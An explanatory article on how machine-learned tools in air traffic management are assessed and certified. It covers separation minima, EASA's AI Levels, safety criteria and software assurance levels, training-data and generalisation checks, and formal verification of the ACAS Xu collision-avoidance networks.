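# Assuring AI in air traffic management: verification, regression testing and controller oversight

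## How air traffic is controlled and where automated decisions enter

Air traffic management is the set of services that keep aircraft safely apart and match the number of flights to what the airspace and airports can handle. People make most of the decisions, with the help of a lot of software. Some of that software now includes machine-learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Assurance is the work of producing evidence that such software is safe enough to use. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on when the software acts, before or during a flight, because people have hours to correct a mistake in the previous day's plan but may have only seconds to correct one on final approach.

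### Planning the flow

Air traffic management for a flight from Sofia to London begins long before boarding. Flow managers compare the expected traffic with the declared capacity of each airport and each sector (a block of airspace under one controller or a small team), and they delay or reroute flights where demand is too high. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European traffic, sometimes starts planning for the ski season or a large sporting event more than a year ahead, according to LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) divides the work into a strategic phase that lasts until roughly two days before the flight, a pre-tactical phase that refines the plan, and a tactical phase that adjusts it on the day.

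EUROCONTROL's Network Manager runs air traffic flow management centrally, with flow management positions in the local control units, as the Bulgarian provider BULATSA explains in *Air traffic flow management (ATFM)*. If a sector over Germany is full at the hour when the Sofia flight would cross it, the flight usually takes off later. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a Command Center for the same purpose. Managers there will use new software, FMDS, to adjust schedules and trajectories, according to the Department of Transportation. The FAA already uses AI at this stage. Its SMART tool predicts traffic flows and recommends plans before departure, according to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*. The agency is extending the tool to all 22 US en route centres, as Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*.

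A bad flow plan causes delay or sends a controller more aircraft than one person can comfortably handle. A controller still directs the aircraft, so a bad plan does not by itself bring two of them too close together.

### Separation in the air

After take-off, controllers take over the decisions and plan only minutes ahead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes teams of controllers who each run a sector and hand aircraft over safely to the next one, while supervisors watch the wider flow and check for emergencies. A busy sector often has two people. At US en route centres, they are the radar controller, who talks to the pilots, and the radar associate, who plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. MITRE, a research organisation, analysed these positions for the FAA.

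Controllers' central task is to find conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that will come too close if nobody acts, and to issue clearances that resolve them. A clearance might tell a pilot to climb to a certain level or turn to a certain heading. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an assessor checks that the controller resolves the conflict, monitors whether the action is working, adjusts it if necessary, and leaves the traffic well placed for the next sector. The researchers tested AI agents against much of that list but not all of it. For instance, they fixed coordination with other sectors in advance. Software has long helped controllers find conflicts. Current US systems predict them up to 15 minutes ahead, according to The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026).

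A separation minimum is the smallest distance or time that the rules allow between two aircraft. Away from the runway, a pair of aircraft needs either the vertical minimum, usually 1,000 feet, or the horizontal one. The horizontal minimum depends on how accurately the controller's surveillance equipment locates aircraft. In a 2017 text of its rules for approach areas with a single radar, the FAA required 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 km) within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles beyond that, though some better radars allowed the 3-mile minimum farther out. Radar measures direction as an angle, so the same angular error produces a larger position error for a more distant aircraft.

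Wake turbulence adds a second requirement. A wing that produces lift leaves a pair of rotating columns of air behind it, which sink and fade over a few minutes. Heavier aircraft leave stronger ones, and a light aircraft that flies into them can roll out of control. The wake minimum therefore depends on which aircraft leads and which follows. If *r* is the radar minimum and *w*(*i*, *j*) the wake minimum when aircraft *j* follows aircraft *i*, the required spacing is

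*s*(*i*, *j*) = max(*r*, *w*(*i*, *j*)).

The FAA's guidance to pilots, as reproduced by the flight training company Angle of Attack, gives a separation for small aircraft of 8 miles behind a "super" such as the Airbus A380 and 4 miles behind a Boeing 757. For departures, it gives intervals of two to four minutes.

The spacing two aircraft need depends on which one is in front. Older rules handled this badly because they sorted aircraft mostly by maximum take-off weight and required 4 miles whenever one "heavy" followed another. FAA's *JO 7110.126A* explains that this distance suits a Boeing 767 behind a much larger 747 but is more than some other heavy pairs need, including a 747 behind a 767. The FAA redrew its categories, and FAA's *Explanation of Changes* records their move into the main controllers' order, though only for terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports. En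 route centres keep the older standards, which can also depend on altitude and speed. FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets 5 miles behind a super, but a heavy aircraft following it needs 6 when the super is at or below about 24,000 feet and slower than 250 knots. Any software that calculates spacing has to apply the minima for the airspace the aircraft are in.

### Arrival, landing and the last two minutes

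As the Sofia flight nears London, controllers decide its place in the landing order. The order matters because of the wake minima. Suppose two heavy and two small aircraft are due to land on one runway, and the minima are 6 miles for a small aircraft behind a heavy one (the figure in LA ARTCC's *Radar Separation*, a training page), 4 miles for heavy behind heavy, and 3 miles for every other pair. If the types alternate with a heavy in front, the gaps add up to 15 miles. If both small aircraft land first, they add up to 10. At 140 knots, a common approach speed, the 5-mile difference saves a little over two minutes of runway time.

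Arrival management software proposes such orders, and at some airports a spacing tool also shows how closely each aircraft may follow the one ahead. The approach controller then uses headings and speeds to put every aircraft on the final approach at the required distance. The same training page gives the minimum spacing within 10 miles of the runway as 2.5 miles, subject to conditions. One condition is that a super or heavy aircraft may only be the following aircraft in a pair.

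The tower controller clears an aircraft to land after checking that the runway is clear or will be in time. Runway clearances often depend on the controller's judgement about the next few seconds. Under the FAA's pilot guidance, for example, a controller may clear a departure behind a larger aircraft before the required gap exists, given reasonable assurance that it will exist when the take-off roll starts. The pilot makes the final decision on landing and can abandon the approach and climb away.

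Safety nets are automatic alerts that warn of imminent danger after normal control has failed to prevent it. On the ground, short-term conflict alert projects radar tracks forward, typically by up to two minutes, and warns the controller if two of them come too close. In the cockpit, a collision avoidance system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend well under a minute before a possible collision. Pilots must follow that instruction even when the controller has told them to do the opposite. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed its collision avoidance system.

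A safety net is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the tools it backs up. If a conflict alert used predictions from the same learned model as the controller's planning tool, one error in the model could cause both to miss the same conflict.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Most automation in air traffic control follows rules that people wrote down. For example, the Automated Terminal Proximity Alert (ATPA), a function on US approach controllers' displays, compares the gap between two arriving aircraft with the minimum for that pair. When the FAA revised its wake categories, engineers had to add the new categories to the displays and modify ATPA to match. *Wake Turbulence Separation Recategorization*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists the modification as complete for single runways and still under way for staggered approaches to a pair of runways.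 The work may be slow, but an engineer can compare the new separation table with the FAA order and see which pairs of aircraft the change affects.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. EASA's definition of AI also includes systems that reason from explicit knowledge. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, its guidance for developers of machine learning, works through an air traffic example in which a model predicts climb and descent rates to improve forecasts of where an aircraft will be and when. How fast an airliner climbs depends on its weight, the weather and the airline's habits, and the ground system lacks data on some of these. No written rule covers all of them, so developers fit a model to recorded flights.

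Engineers have no table of rules to check afterwards. EASA (2026) describes the resulting difficulties in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Performance depends heavily on the training and operational data, requirements may not fully describe the behaviour, and a change in traffic, data quality or the model itself can degrade the results. People may also trust the output too much or too little.

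The terms for checking software are the same for both kinds. Verification checks whether the software meets its written requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements, and the software that meets them, serve users' actual needs in operation. Certification is an authority's formal confirmation that a product or organisation complies with the applicable rules. Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to find out whether the change broke anything that worked before.

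### EASA's AI Levels

Software that shows a controller a prediction needs a different safety argument from software that sends the instruction itself. EASA makes this distinction with its AI Levels, which run from 0 to 3 according to how much an AI system decides or does relative to its human user. The names of the four main levels below follow EASA's 2026 paper. The sub-level definitions come from the 2024 concept paper, which had no Level 0. A blog post on the proposed 2026 revision, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports the same division into sub-levels. The air traffic examples are illustrations, not EASA rulings.

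| AI Level | What the system does | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making | Sorts recorded radar tracks for an archive |
| **1** AI augmentation and assistance: **1A** human augmentation | Supports the user in taking in and analysing information; the user has full authority | Shows the controller a predicted climb path |
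| **1B** human assistance | Supports the user's choice between options; the user has full authority | Proposes a landing order for the controller to accept or change |
| **2** Human-AI cooperation or collaboration: **2A** cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Sends a new heading to the aircraft by data link once the controller has approved it |
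| **2B** collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions itself; the user supervises, can intervene in every action and has partial authority | Resolves some of a sector's conflicts while the controller handles the rest |
| **3** Advanced automation | Runs automated operations with limited or no real-time human intervention | Separates all the traffic in a sector; a person steps in only after an alert |

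A system that offers only two options, such as accepting or amending a suggested value, already counts as Level 1B. The data link example is ambiguous because the 2024 paper places automatic execution of a human decision in Level 2A, yet a note in the same paper allows some automatic execution at Level 1. EASA has applicants assume the higher level when in doubt. A system with several functions takes the level of its highest-level function, and that level stays fixed even if staff use the system more cautiously on some days.

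In the proposed revision it published for comment in June, EASA (2026) noted that the user at Level 3 may be at a remote location or absent. The AI Levels measure how work and authority are divided, not how dangerous a system is. A Level 1A display that shows a wrong distance can do more harm than a Level 2A function that sends routine radio frequency changes. A separate grade, the assurance level, covers the consequences of failure.

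### Who provides, builds and oversees

An air navigation service provider, such as NATS in the United Kingdom or BULATSA in Bulgaria, runs air traffic control in an area. Companies such as Thales build much of the equipment, although some providers develop their own software. National authorities oversee the providers, and in the European Union they share that work with EASA, which also drafts the common rules.

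Regulation (EU) 2017/373 makes the provider responsible for the safety of its "functional system", which includes staff and procedures as well as hardware and software. Even if a supplier shows that its prediction model is accurate, the provider must still show that the model, the display, the controllers and their procedures are safe together.

In the United States, the FAA fills two of these roles. Its Air Traffic Organization provides the service, and another part of the agency oversees it under an internal order on air traffic safety oversight. In *JO 7110.659B* (2015), an earlier order on wake separation, the FAA's director of air traffic procedures cites the oversight order and the Air Traffic Organization's safety management manual, states that the safety documentation is complete, and concludes that the change needs no further risk analysis. A European provider planning a comparable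 change would have to notify an authority outside its organisation, which could then review the safety case.

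## Setting the safety target and the level of assurance

Before an air navigation service provider tests a new tool, it has to decide how safe the tool must be and how much evidence its software needs. In the European Union, point ATS.OR.205 of Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires a safety assessment of any change to the functional system, and point ATS.OR.210 covers the safety criteria, which are the measurable conditions the change must meet. The provider identifies the hazards, sets the criteria, analyses the risk, compares it with the criteria and reduces it where necessary. It then verifies the result, chooses what to monitor in service, and documents the whole argument in a safety case. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) explains how to do this and warns that following a standard method does not guarantee good results. EASA's *Comment-Response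 Document (CRD) 2025-05 (A)* (2026) shows that amendments to the regulation were still in progress in July 2026, so a provider should check the current wording.

The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) divides similar work into five phases: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse risk, assess risk and treat risk. In the analysis phase, staff estimate how severe and how likely each effect is. They then place each hazard on a scale of risk levels and decide how to reduce the risk. The main difference is that a European provider sets and justifies criteria for each change, while FAA staff use risk levels that the agency has already fixed.

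### Describing the function and finding its hazards

Suppose a provider wants to use a machine-learned component that predicts how fast each aircraft will climb. A planning tool combines the predictions with flight plans and shows the controller a list of conflicts expected in the next 15 minutes. The controller decides what to do about them.

The description has to cover much more than the model. In EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-04* (2019), a draft of more detailed guidance, it includes people's roles, working methods, the technical system and the division of tasks between them. It also includes a baseline, which is the operation before the change. An assessment valid in one environment may be invalid in another. If the provider assesses the climb predictor for airliners cruising over Bulgaria, it cannot assume that the result holds for departures from London.

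The FAA manual offers a useful starting point for the list of hazards. Equipment can stop providing a service (loss of function) or provide it inaccurately (malfunction). Malfunction is often worse because people may not notice it. In one of the manual's examples, an airport's radio glide slope, which guides pilots down to the runway, fails in cloud. If the signal disappears, the pilot abandons the approach and nothing worse happens, but if it is misleading, the aircraft may crash. For the climb predictor, a blank conflict list is a loss of function, while a list that omits one real conflict is a malfunction.

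EASA also expects the provider to look for hazards in normal operation, when nothing has failed. A controller who gets an accurate conflict list every day may spend less time scanning the radar display. False conflicts can be a hazard too, since they take attention away from real ones. The provider can leave out hazards that are not credible only if it can show that their risk is insignificant.

The 2019 proposal supplements the list of failures with a "success approach", an assessment of how much the system reduces risk when it works as intended. Without this assessment, a provider could install a very reliable tool that finds too few conflicts to be useful.

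### Rating severity and likelihood

The FAA manual has five severity levels:

| Severity | Meaning, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Little or no effect on the service and no immediate safety consequence |
| Minor | Someone has to intervene, with ample time or distance to avoid an accident |
| Major | An accident is possible without a timely response, but never becomes imminent |
| Hazardous | There is little or no time to react and an accident is imminent without immediate action, or an accident happens without a death or substantial damage to the airframe |
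| Catastrophic | An accident with at least one death |

Staff rate severity first and likelihood second. To estimate likelihood, they divide the number of times they expect an effect by the number of operations or flight hours that expose aircraft to it. An effect that occurs at least once per 1,000 operations or flight hours is "frequent", and one that occurs less often but at least once per 100,000 is "probable". A clean record does not justify a likelihood of zero, because the facility may not yet have met the conditions that expose the hazard. The manual requires quantitative data for complex changes, such as changes to separation standards.

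In one of the manual's examples, a controller acts on incorrect aircraft positions. The manual rates the effect as Major, assuming that the pilots act in time and the aircraft pass between 100 and 500 feet apart, though it allows a different rating where the details differ. Because this rating already relies on the pilots, an analyst who starts from "Major" and then takes further credit for the cockpit collision avoidance system may count the same protection twice.

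European providers may design their own severity schemes within EASA's limits. For example, a death must count the same whether a person or a machine caused it, and each harmful effect must fit exactly one category. FAA Order 8040.4C also allows a part of the agency to use its own risk method for a change that affects no other part.

### Three kinds of safety criterion

An absolute criterion sets a fixed level of risk, such as a maximum number of collisions per flight hour. A relative criterion, usually "as safe as before", compares the risk after the change with the risk before it, or with that of a similar system elsewhere. A proxy criterion replaces risk with a factor that affects it and is easier to measure. The categories overlap, since a provider can set either a fixed limit for a proxy or a limit on how much the proxy may change.

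EASA accepts a proxy if the provider can justify a causal link between it and harm, treat it independently of any other proxies, and measure it with adequate certainty. EASA's example is a control tower that replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones. Nobody can say how many accidents the new strips will cause or prevent, but the provider can use cameras and eye-trackers in a simulation to measure how long controllers look down instead of out of the window. One possible criterion is that this time does not increase significantly. Another is that the share of flights given the wrong departure route falls by more than 20%.

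Proxies are hard to combine when they have no common unit. In another of EASA's examples, a wind farm near an airport makes light flicker in the tower. Darker glass would reduce the flicker but make aircraft harder to see, and in the example's simulation, controllers make more errors than before even with the best glass. The provider could improve the radar to compensate, but it cannot directly weigh the lower radar risk against the higher error rate, so it can only argue that the improvement is big enough.

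A criterion also has to state how often the system must meet it. EASA points out that "accurate to 5 metres" is incomplete because no real system is always that accurate. A criterion for landing spacing would have to limit how often aircraft may end up closer than their minimum spacing.

### The case for and against relative targets

A relative target is attractive because the provider can often test it by running the old and new systems in simulation with the same traffic and similar controllers. Many of the simulation's flaws affect both systems and partly cancel out in the comparison. An absolute accident rate is much harder to estimate. EASA lists sources of uncertainty in such estimates, including simplified models, omitted rare events, unreported incidents and disagreement among experts.

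"As safe as before" is only a good target if the old system was safe enough. The 2019 proposal gives the example of an airport with many runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on the runway when it should not be. A new tool could leave that number unchanged and still meet the target. The provider therefore demands an improvement from a tool that warns of conflicting runway clearances. Controller error causes 23% of the incursions, and 22% of those errors involve forgetting something. Multiplying the two gives about 5%, so the target is 5% fewer runway conflicts. This calculation is too simple because it assumes that the tool prevents every conflict of this kind, that incursion statistics carry over to runway conflicts, and that traffic does not grow.

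Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten successive changes each raise risk by 2%, the final risk is about 22% higher than at the start, even though each change seemed almost harmless. The phrase "no significant increase" is another weakness, because a small experiment may have too few controllers to detect a real difference. The provider should state in advance the largest increase it would accept, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

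An absolute target avoids the drift and helps suppliers. According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, a reference article on aviation safety, numerical targets for lower-level events let manufacturers design equipment without analysing the entire system. Providers can later check these targets against actual occurrences. A sensible compromise is to compare the new system with a measured baseline and set a fixed ceiling that no series of changes may exceed.

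### The assurance level scales

Safety criteria apply to the whole service, while the assurance level applies to software and sets how rigorously developers and verifiers must work. Under EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019), the provider's process specifies for each level whether an activity or objective is required with independence (someone other than the developer does the verification), required without independence, or not required.

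Several standards define assurance levels. ED-12C, which the US body RTCA publishes as DO-178C, covers airborne software. ED-109A, or DO-278A in the United States, adapts it for ground systems. ED-153 is a separate European guideline for air navigation services and uses software assurance levels (SWALs).

| Worst effect of failure on the aircraft (airborne scale) | Airborne level, ED-12C/DO-178C | Ground level, ED-109A/DO-278A | Ground level, ED-153 (by rank only) |
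|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | AL 1 | SWAL 1 |
| Hazardous | B | AL 2 | SWAL 2 |
| Major | C | AL 3 | SWAL 3 |
| No airborne counterpart | – | AL 4 | – |
| Minor | D | AL 5 | SWAL 4 |
| No safety effect | E | AL 6 | – |

The ED-153 column shows only how the levels rank in strictness, so SWAL 3 and AL 3 do not necessarily require the same work. EASA advises providers not to combine provisions from different standards, because each standards group checked only its own document for consistency.

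To choose a level, the provider considers the worst credible effect of a software failure and how likely that effect is. EASA lets the provider also consider architectural and procedural defences. If the provider cannot show that software components are independent of each other, they all take the level of the most critical one. In the United States, FAA (2022) describes a similar sequence in its guidance on acquiring new systems. An early assessment uses severity alone to assign a target likelihood and a development assurance level. The developer may later propose a lower level because of the system's architecture, but must tell the programme office so that the reduction can be evaluated and approved.

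### From an accident rate to one software function

The following example shows what such a reduction can involve. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a provider will tolerate one mid-air collision per billion flight hours. It identifies ten possible causes and gives each an equal share, so the planning tool may contribute one collision per 10 billion flight hours, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. (A real provider would divide the total according to evidence about each cause.)

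The dangerous failure is a hidden conflict, meaning a real conflict that the software leaves off the list. A collision then requires three more things to go wrong. The controller fails to notice the conflict, the safety nets fail to prevent a collision, and the aircraft happen to be on paths that actually meet. If *f* is the rate of hidden conflicts per flight hour and *c*, *n* and *g* are the probabilities of those three events, each given the ones before it, the target is

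*f* × *c* × *n* × *g* ≤ 10⁻¹⁰.

If each probability is 1 in 100, one hidden conflict in a million ends in a collision, and the software may hide at most one conflict per 10,000 flight hours. If the provider takes no credit for the controller, *c* becomes 1 and the limit tightens to one per million flight hours.

To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the looser limit, the provider would need about 30,000 representative flight hours without a hidden conflict, compared with about three million for the stricter limit.

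Suppose the provider also has a table for choosing the SWAL when the worst effect is a fatal accident. It assigns SWAL 1 if more than 1 in 1,000 failures would end in the accident, SWAL 2 down to 1 in 100,000, SWAL 3 down to 1 in 10 million, and SWAL 4 below that. The tool would need SWAL 2 without the controller, but only SWAL 3 with the controller. The provider still has to check separately how often the software hides conflicts, because developers can complete every SWAL 3 activity and still produce software that hides too many.

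### When the controller relies on the same wrong data

The credit for the controller depends on *c*, the probability that the controller misses a conflict *that the software has hidden*. That probability may be far higher than the probability of missing an ordinary conflict. If the controller has come to find conflicts mainly through the list, an omission also removes the prompt to look.

Let *s* be the share of software failures that are certain to mislead the controller too. In the remaining failures, the controller still misses 1 conflict in 100. Then

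*c* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01.

Even if *s* is only 1%, *c* roughly doubles, and the controller's credit falls by half. The table shows the results for an *s* of 20%, first with independent safety nets and then with safety nets that the same error also defeats.

| Assumption | Hidden conflicts that end in collision | Tolerable rate of hidden conflicts | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the controller | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million flight hours | SWAL 2 |
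| Controller fully independent | 1 in 1 million | 1 per 10,000 flight hours | SWAL 3 |
| Error misleads the controller in 20% of failures | About 1 in 48,000 | About 1 per 208,000 flight hours | SWAL 2 |
| Error also defeats the safety nets in those failures | About 1 in 500 | About 1 per 20 million flight hours | SWAL 1 |

In the last case, the software needs a higher assurance level than it did with no credit for the controller, because the original calculation also assumed independent safety nets. Under the 2019 EASA proposal, designers should look for this kind of problem by considering every reasonably foreseeable common cause of failure, and should return to the risk evaluation if a design creates a new dependency with the safety nets.

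A higher assurance level does not prevent every shared error. For example, an aircraft's transponder, which reports its altitude, might send the wrong value. The planning tool, the controller's display and the short-term conflict alert may all use that value, and so may the collision avoidance system in a nearby aircraft. The software could process the value perfectly and still fail to show the conflict. Checking the input against another source, or requiring the pilot to confirm the altitude by radio, would address this kind of error.

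If the error comes from the learned climb model instead, the radar display may still show the aircraft's actual climb, but this independent information helps only if the controller looks at it in time. A provider that wants the credit should therefore write the controller's part as a safety requirement, with a response time and an acceptable workload, and support the value of *c* with measurements of how often controllers catch this type of error. Without that evidence, it is safer to set *c* to 1 and develop the software to the higher level.

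## Verifying a machine-learned component

Once a provider has set the assurance level, developers must produce evidence for it. For ordinary ground software, ED-109A/DO-278A bases this evidence on written requirements. Developers break the requirements into smaller ones, trace these to the source code and test the program against them. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Tracing and coverage mean little for a trained network, so developers need other evidence instead.

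### What carries over from ordinary software

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) works through the objectives of DO-178C, the airborne counterpart of the ground standard. DO-178C requires tracing from requirements to code and from code to requirements. If a rule-based spacing tool has to keep a small aircraft 6 miles behind a heavy one, a reviewer can find the line of code that does this, and can trace any other line back to the requirement it serves. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are thousands or millions of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts, and nobody can identify which of them handle a particular case, such as a turboprop climbing on a hot day.

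Structural coverage fails for a different reason. In ordinary code, a line that no test reaches may contain an unintended function or mean that a test is missing. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so nearly any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one random input covered 100% of the code. A developer could meet the coverage objective with that single test and learn almost nothing about the weights.

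Developers can still test a machine-learned component against requirements. For example, a provider can require that the average error in predicted climb rate for jets stay below 200 feet per minute, and developers can measure that error. But such requirements describe only part of the component's behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the rest comes from the training data. A gap in the data can therefore do the same harm as a missing requirement.

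Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to comply with the existing standard at Level D, the lowest airborne level with a safety effect. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the tracing problem does not arise. This is a fair reading of the standard, but it works only because Level D requires so little. A planning tool at a higher level would still need a way to verify what the network has learned.

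### The operational design domain

EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes learning assurance for machine-learned components, which means planned activities that give confidence in a component's data, training and performance, including its performance on inputs it was not trained on. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. Developers train and verify a model in the first half, then turn it into operational software and verify it again in the second.

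Verification starts with the operational design domain, the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the component is meant to work. For a model that predicts climb rates, it might cover aircraft types, altitudes, temperatures, winds and the quality of the radar data. These ranges can depend on each other. A turboprop cannot climb as high as a jet, so listing a separate minimum and maximum for each input would include combinations that never occur.

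The model's domain may be narrower than the whole system's. A provider could run its planning tool in all weather, for example, but use the learned predictions only away from thunderstorms. The tool must then detect when conditions leave the model's domain. Developers also identify edge cases, in which one parameter has a rare value, and corner cases, in which several do at once. EASA expects specialists to review the domain early, because developers use it to choose the data and the tests.

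### Correct, complete and representative data

Errors can enter the data through faulty sensors, wrong labels or attempts to clean it. If a developer deletes unusually steep climbs as outliers, the model may never learn how a lightly loaded jet behaves. If the developer fills gaps in a radar track with average values, the recorded climb looks smoother than the real one. EASA therefore wants every data set traced back to its source, with each operation along the way reproducible.

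Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain. One way to check this is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. With five parameters and ten intervals for each, there are 100,000 cells. A million recorded climbs would give an average of ten per cell, but traffic concentrates on certain routes and aircraft types, so many cells would be empty. Experts have to decide which empty cells matter and which describe impossible flights. With ten parameters there would be 10 billion cells, too many for simple counting to help much.

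A data set is representative if conditions occur in it in the same proportions as in operation. Statistical tests can compare, say, the altitudes in the data set with those in current traffic. Completeness and representativeness conflict, because a data set with realistic proportions contains few rare cases, and adding more distorts the proportions. One solution is to estimate the overall error rate on a representative test set and examine rare conditions on a separate one.

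### Training, testing and implementation

Developers divide the data into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set held back for the final evaluation. For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two. With radar data, it is safer to assign each flight, or even each day, entirely to one set, because two points recorded a few seconds apart on the same climb are almost identical.

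Developers try to choose a model that is flexible enough to capture real patterns but not so flexible that it learns accidents of its training data. They also show that training gives similar results when they vary the data slightly or start from different random weights. They must freeze the model, since EASA does not yet accept components that continue to learn in service. If developers change the model in response to poor test results, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

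Next, developers convert the trained model into software for the operational computer. They may change its file format, round its weights to fewer digits or use a different mathematical library, any of which can alter the output. EASA has them state in advance how much difference is acceptable, run the test data through the final version and explain any discrepancy. They also repeat the stability and robustness checks on that version. Finally, they check that the verification was complete, including that the tests covered every pair of parameters in the domain.

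A provider that buys a finished model still needs its own test set. It can rely on the supplier's documentation of the training only if that documentation is good enough.

### A generalisation bound in numbers

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data as on the data developers used to build it. A generalisation bound puts a mathematical limit on the difference. EASA asks applicants to provide such bounds and gives one example based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. For models that answer yes or no, it is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If *d* is the VC dimension, *N* the number of training examples and *δ* the accepted chance that the bound fails, then

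error on new data − error on training data < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *N*}.

Suppose a model predicts whether an aircraft will reach its assigned level within five minutes. The developer has 100,000 independent training examples and accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails. For a very simple model with *d* = 10, the expression under the root is (10 × 9.90 + 3.00) / 100,000, or about 0.00102, and its square root is 0.032. If the model is wrong on 1% of the training examples, it should be wrong on less than 4.2% of new ones.

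A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least comparable to its number of weights. The table uses 10,000, which suits a small network.

| VC dimension | Training examples | Largest difference in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3.2 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 55 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 23 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.24 billion | 1 percentage point |

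A bound of 55 percentage points is useless, and no provider has a billion independent climbs. The bound is loose because it must hold for every model in the family and every possible pattern in the data, including patterns far more difficult than those in real traffic. The network may generalise well even though this formula cannot be used to show that it does.

A large test set gives a much tighter bound because the developer is then checking one fixed model, so the model's flexibility no longer affects the bound. With 100,000 independent test examples and the same 5% risk, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the test error and the true error to √[ln(20) / 200,000], or about 0.4 percentage points.

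Both bounds assume that future flights resemble the recorded ones, so neither holds after a new aircraft type arrives. They also describe average error, and an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points, or 4 predictions in 1,000, is too coarse to support a target such as one hidden conflict per 10,000 flight hours. Developers still need to examine the errors that could hide a conflict.

### Robustness testing

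EASA distinguishes stability under ordinary variation, such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions. To test stability, a developer might take a climb for which the model predicts 1,800 feet per minute, vary the reported speed by 5 knots and the temperature by 2 degrees, and check that the prediction changes by no more than 100 feet per minute. The developer repeats this throughout the operational design domain, especially at its limits.

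Robustness tests add inputs from outside the domain to check whether the system recognises them as such. They also include adversarial cases, which developers find by searching for small changes in the input that cause large errors. These cases matter even without an attacker, because noise could produce a similar input by chance. Developers can add them to the training data to make the next version more robust.

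Even many thousands of tests cover only a tiny share of the possible input combinations. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations.

### Proofs on the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check every input in a chosen region at once. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its original design stores decisions in large lookup tables, and researchers trained neural networks to reproduce these tables in much less memory. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the drone and the other aircraft, and outputs scores for five possible turn instructions. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score.

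According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Reluplex was the first solver of its type made specifically for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

The neurons in these networks pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Once a solver knows which neurons are passing on their values, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but 300 neurons could in principle form 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Reluplex avoided trying them all by postponing the choice for each neuron until the proof needed it. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

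The proofs cover individual decisions, but a drone makes many in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. A later study, *Neural network compression of ACAS Xu early prototype is unsafe* (2022, cited in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, 2025), traced possible sequences of decisions backwards from collisions and reached the conclusion stated in its title. A network can satisfy every property on a list and still be part of an unsafe system, so developers also have to test the decision logic over complete encounters.

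### What current verifiers can handle

The best recent verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the bounds on the final output stay within the safe range, the property holds for the whole input region. If the bounds are too wide to show this, the verifier splits the region and recalculates the bounds for each part.

Suppose two neurons both equal *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the neurons separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input, so they need fewer splits.

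At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. These networks have about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), while the largest network in the competition had 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

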